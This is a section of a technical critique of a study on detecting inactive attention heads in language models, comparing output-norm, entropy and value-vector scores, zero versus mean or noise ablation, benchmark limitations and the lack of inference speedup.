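### What the removals leave open

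Entropy did poorly in the fourteen-model study, which treated low entropy as a sign that a head is inactive. Many low-entropy heads are probably focused sharply on something useful, and removing them along with the sink heads would damage the model. People who prune by entropy usually remove diffuse heads first. The study didn't test that order, so its results aren't evidence against it.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left that order out to protect the early layers, but layer-normalised entropy would already have provided much of that protection, because it flags a head only if its attention is more diffuse than that of other heads in the same layer.

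All the tests concern the lowest-scoring 30% of heads, so they also don't show how the scores rank important heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tested the highest-scoring heads on newer models, including Qwen3 and OLMo-3.1, but it used scores designed for retrieval rather than output norm.

Zero ablation favours output norm, and mean ablation might favour another score. The 12.2% figure also excludes heads that write nearly the same large-norm vector on every input, so it could understate how many heads carry no information about the input.

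The first version also tried replacing the outputs of the flagged heads in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation, instead of zeros. Accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original with more than 11% of heads replaced. More heads could be zeroed within that limit, as expected, because noise that has the same length as the output and is at right angles to it changes the output about 1.4 times as much as zeroing does. For heads with small outputs, the direction of the output therefore doesn't seem to matter much either.

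Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain the advantage of zeros by noting that the values in head outputs average about zero. Zero ablation can still differ from mean ablation. If a head always writes (4, −4), its values average zero, but zeroing the head removes a constant vector of length 5.7 that mean ablation would keep.

All three benchmarks in the published version are multiple choice, and the model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to a few fixed answers. Removing 12% of heads could do more harm when a model writes its own answer, because it makes a new prediction for every token and an early mistake can cause later ones. The first version included some evidence on this from grade-school maths problems where the model has to write out a solution. It reported that more than 10% of heads could be removed, but that figure is an average over several tasks, including these problems,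 and most of the tasks are multiple choice.

Removing heads this way doesn't make the model faster. A head's output norm is available only after the head has computed its attention weights and mixed its value vectors, which is nearly all of its work. First-token weight and entropy save little more, because they need the attention weights. Only the value-vector scores could be calculated early enough to skip most of the work, and they ignore where the head attends. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say they aimed to understand inactive heads, not to speed up inference. Speeding up the model would require either predicting, before each layer runs, which heads will write almost nothing, or deleting a fixed set of heads, which the MMLU results suggest would be between 1% and 5% of them.
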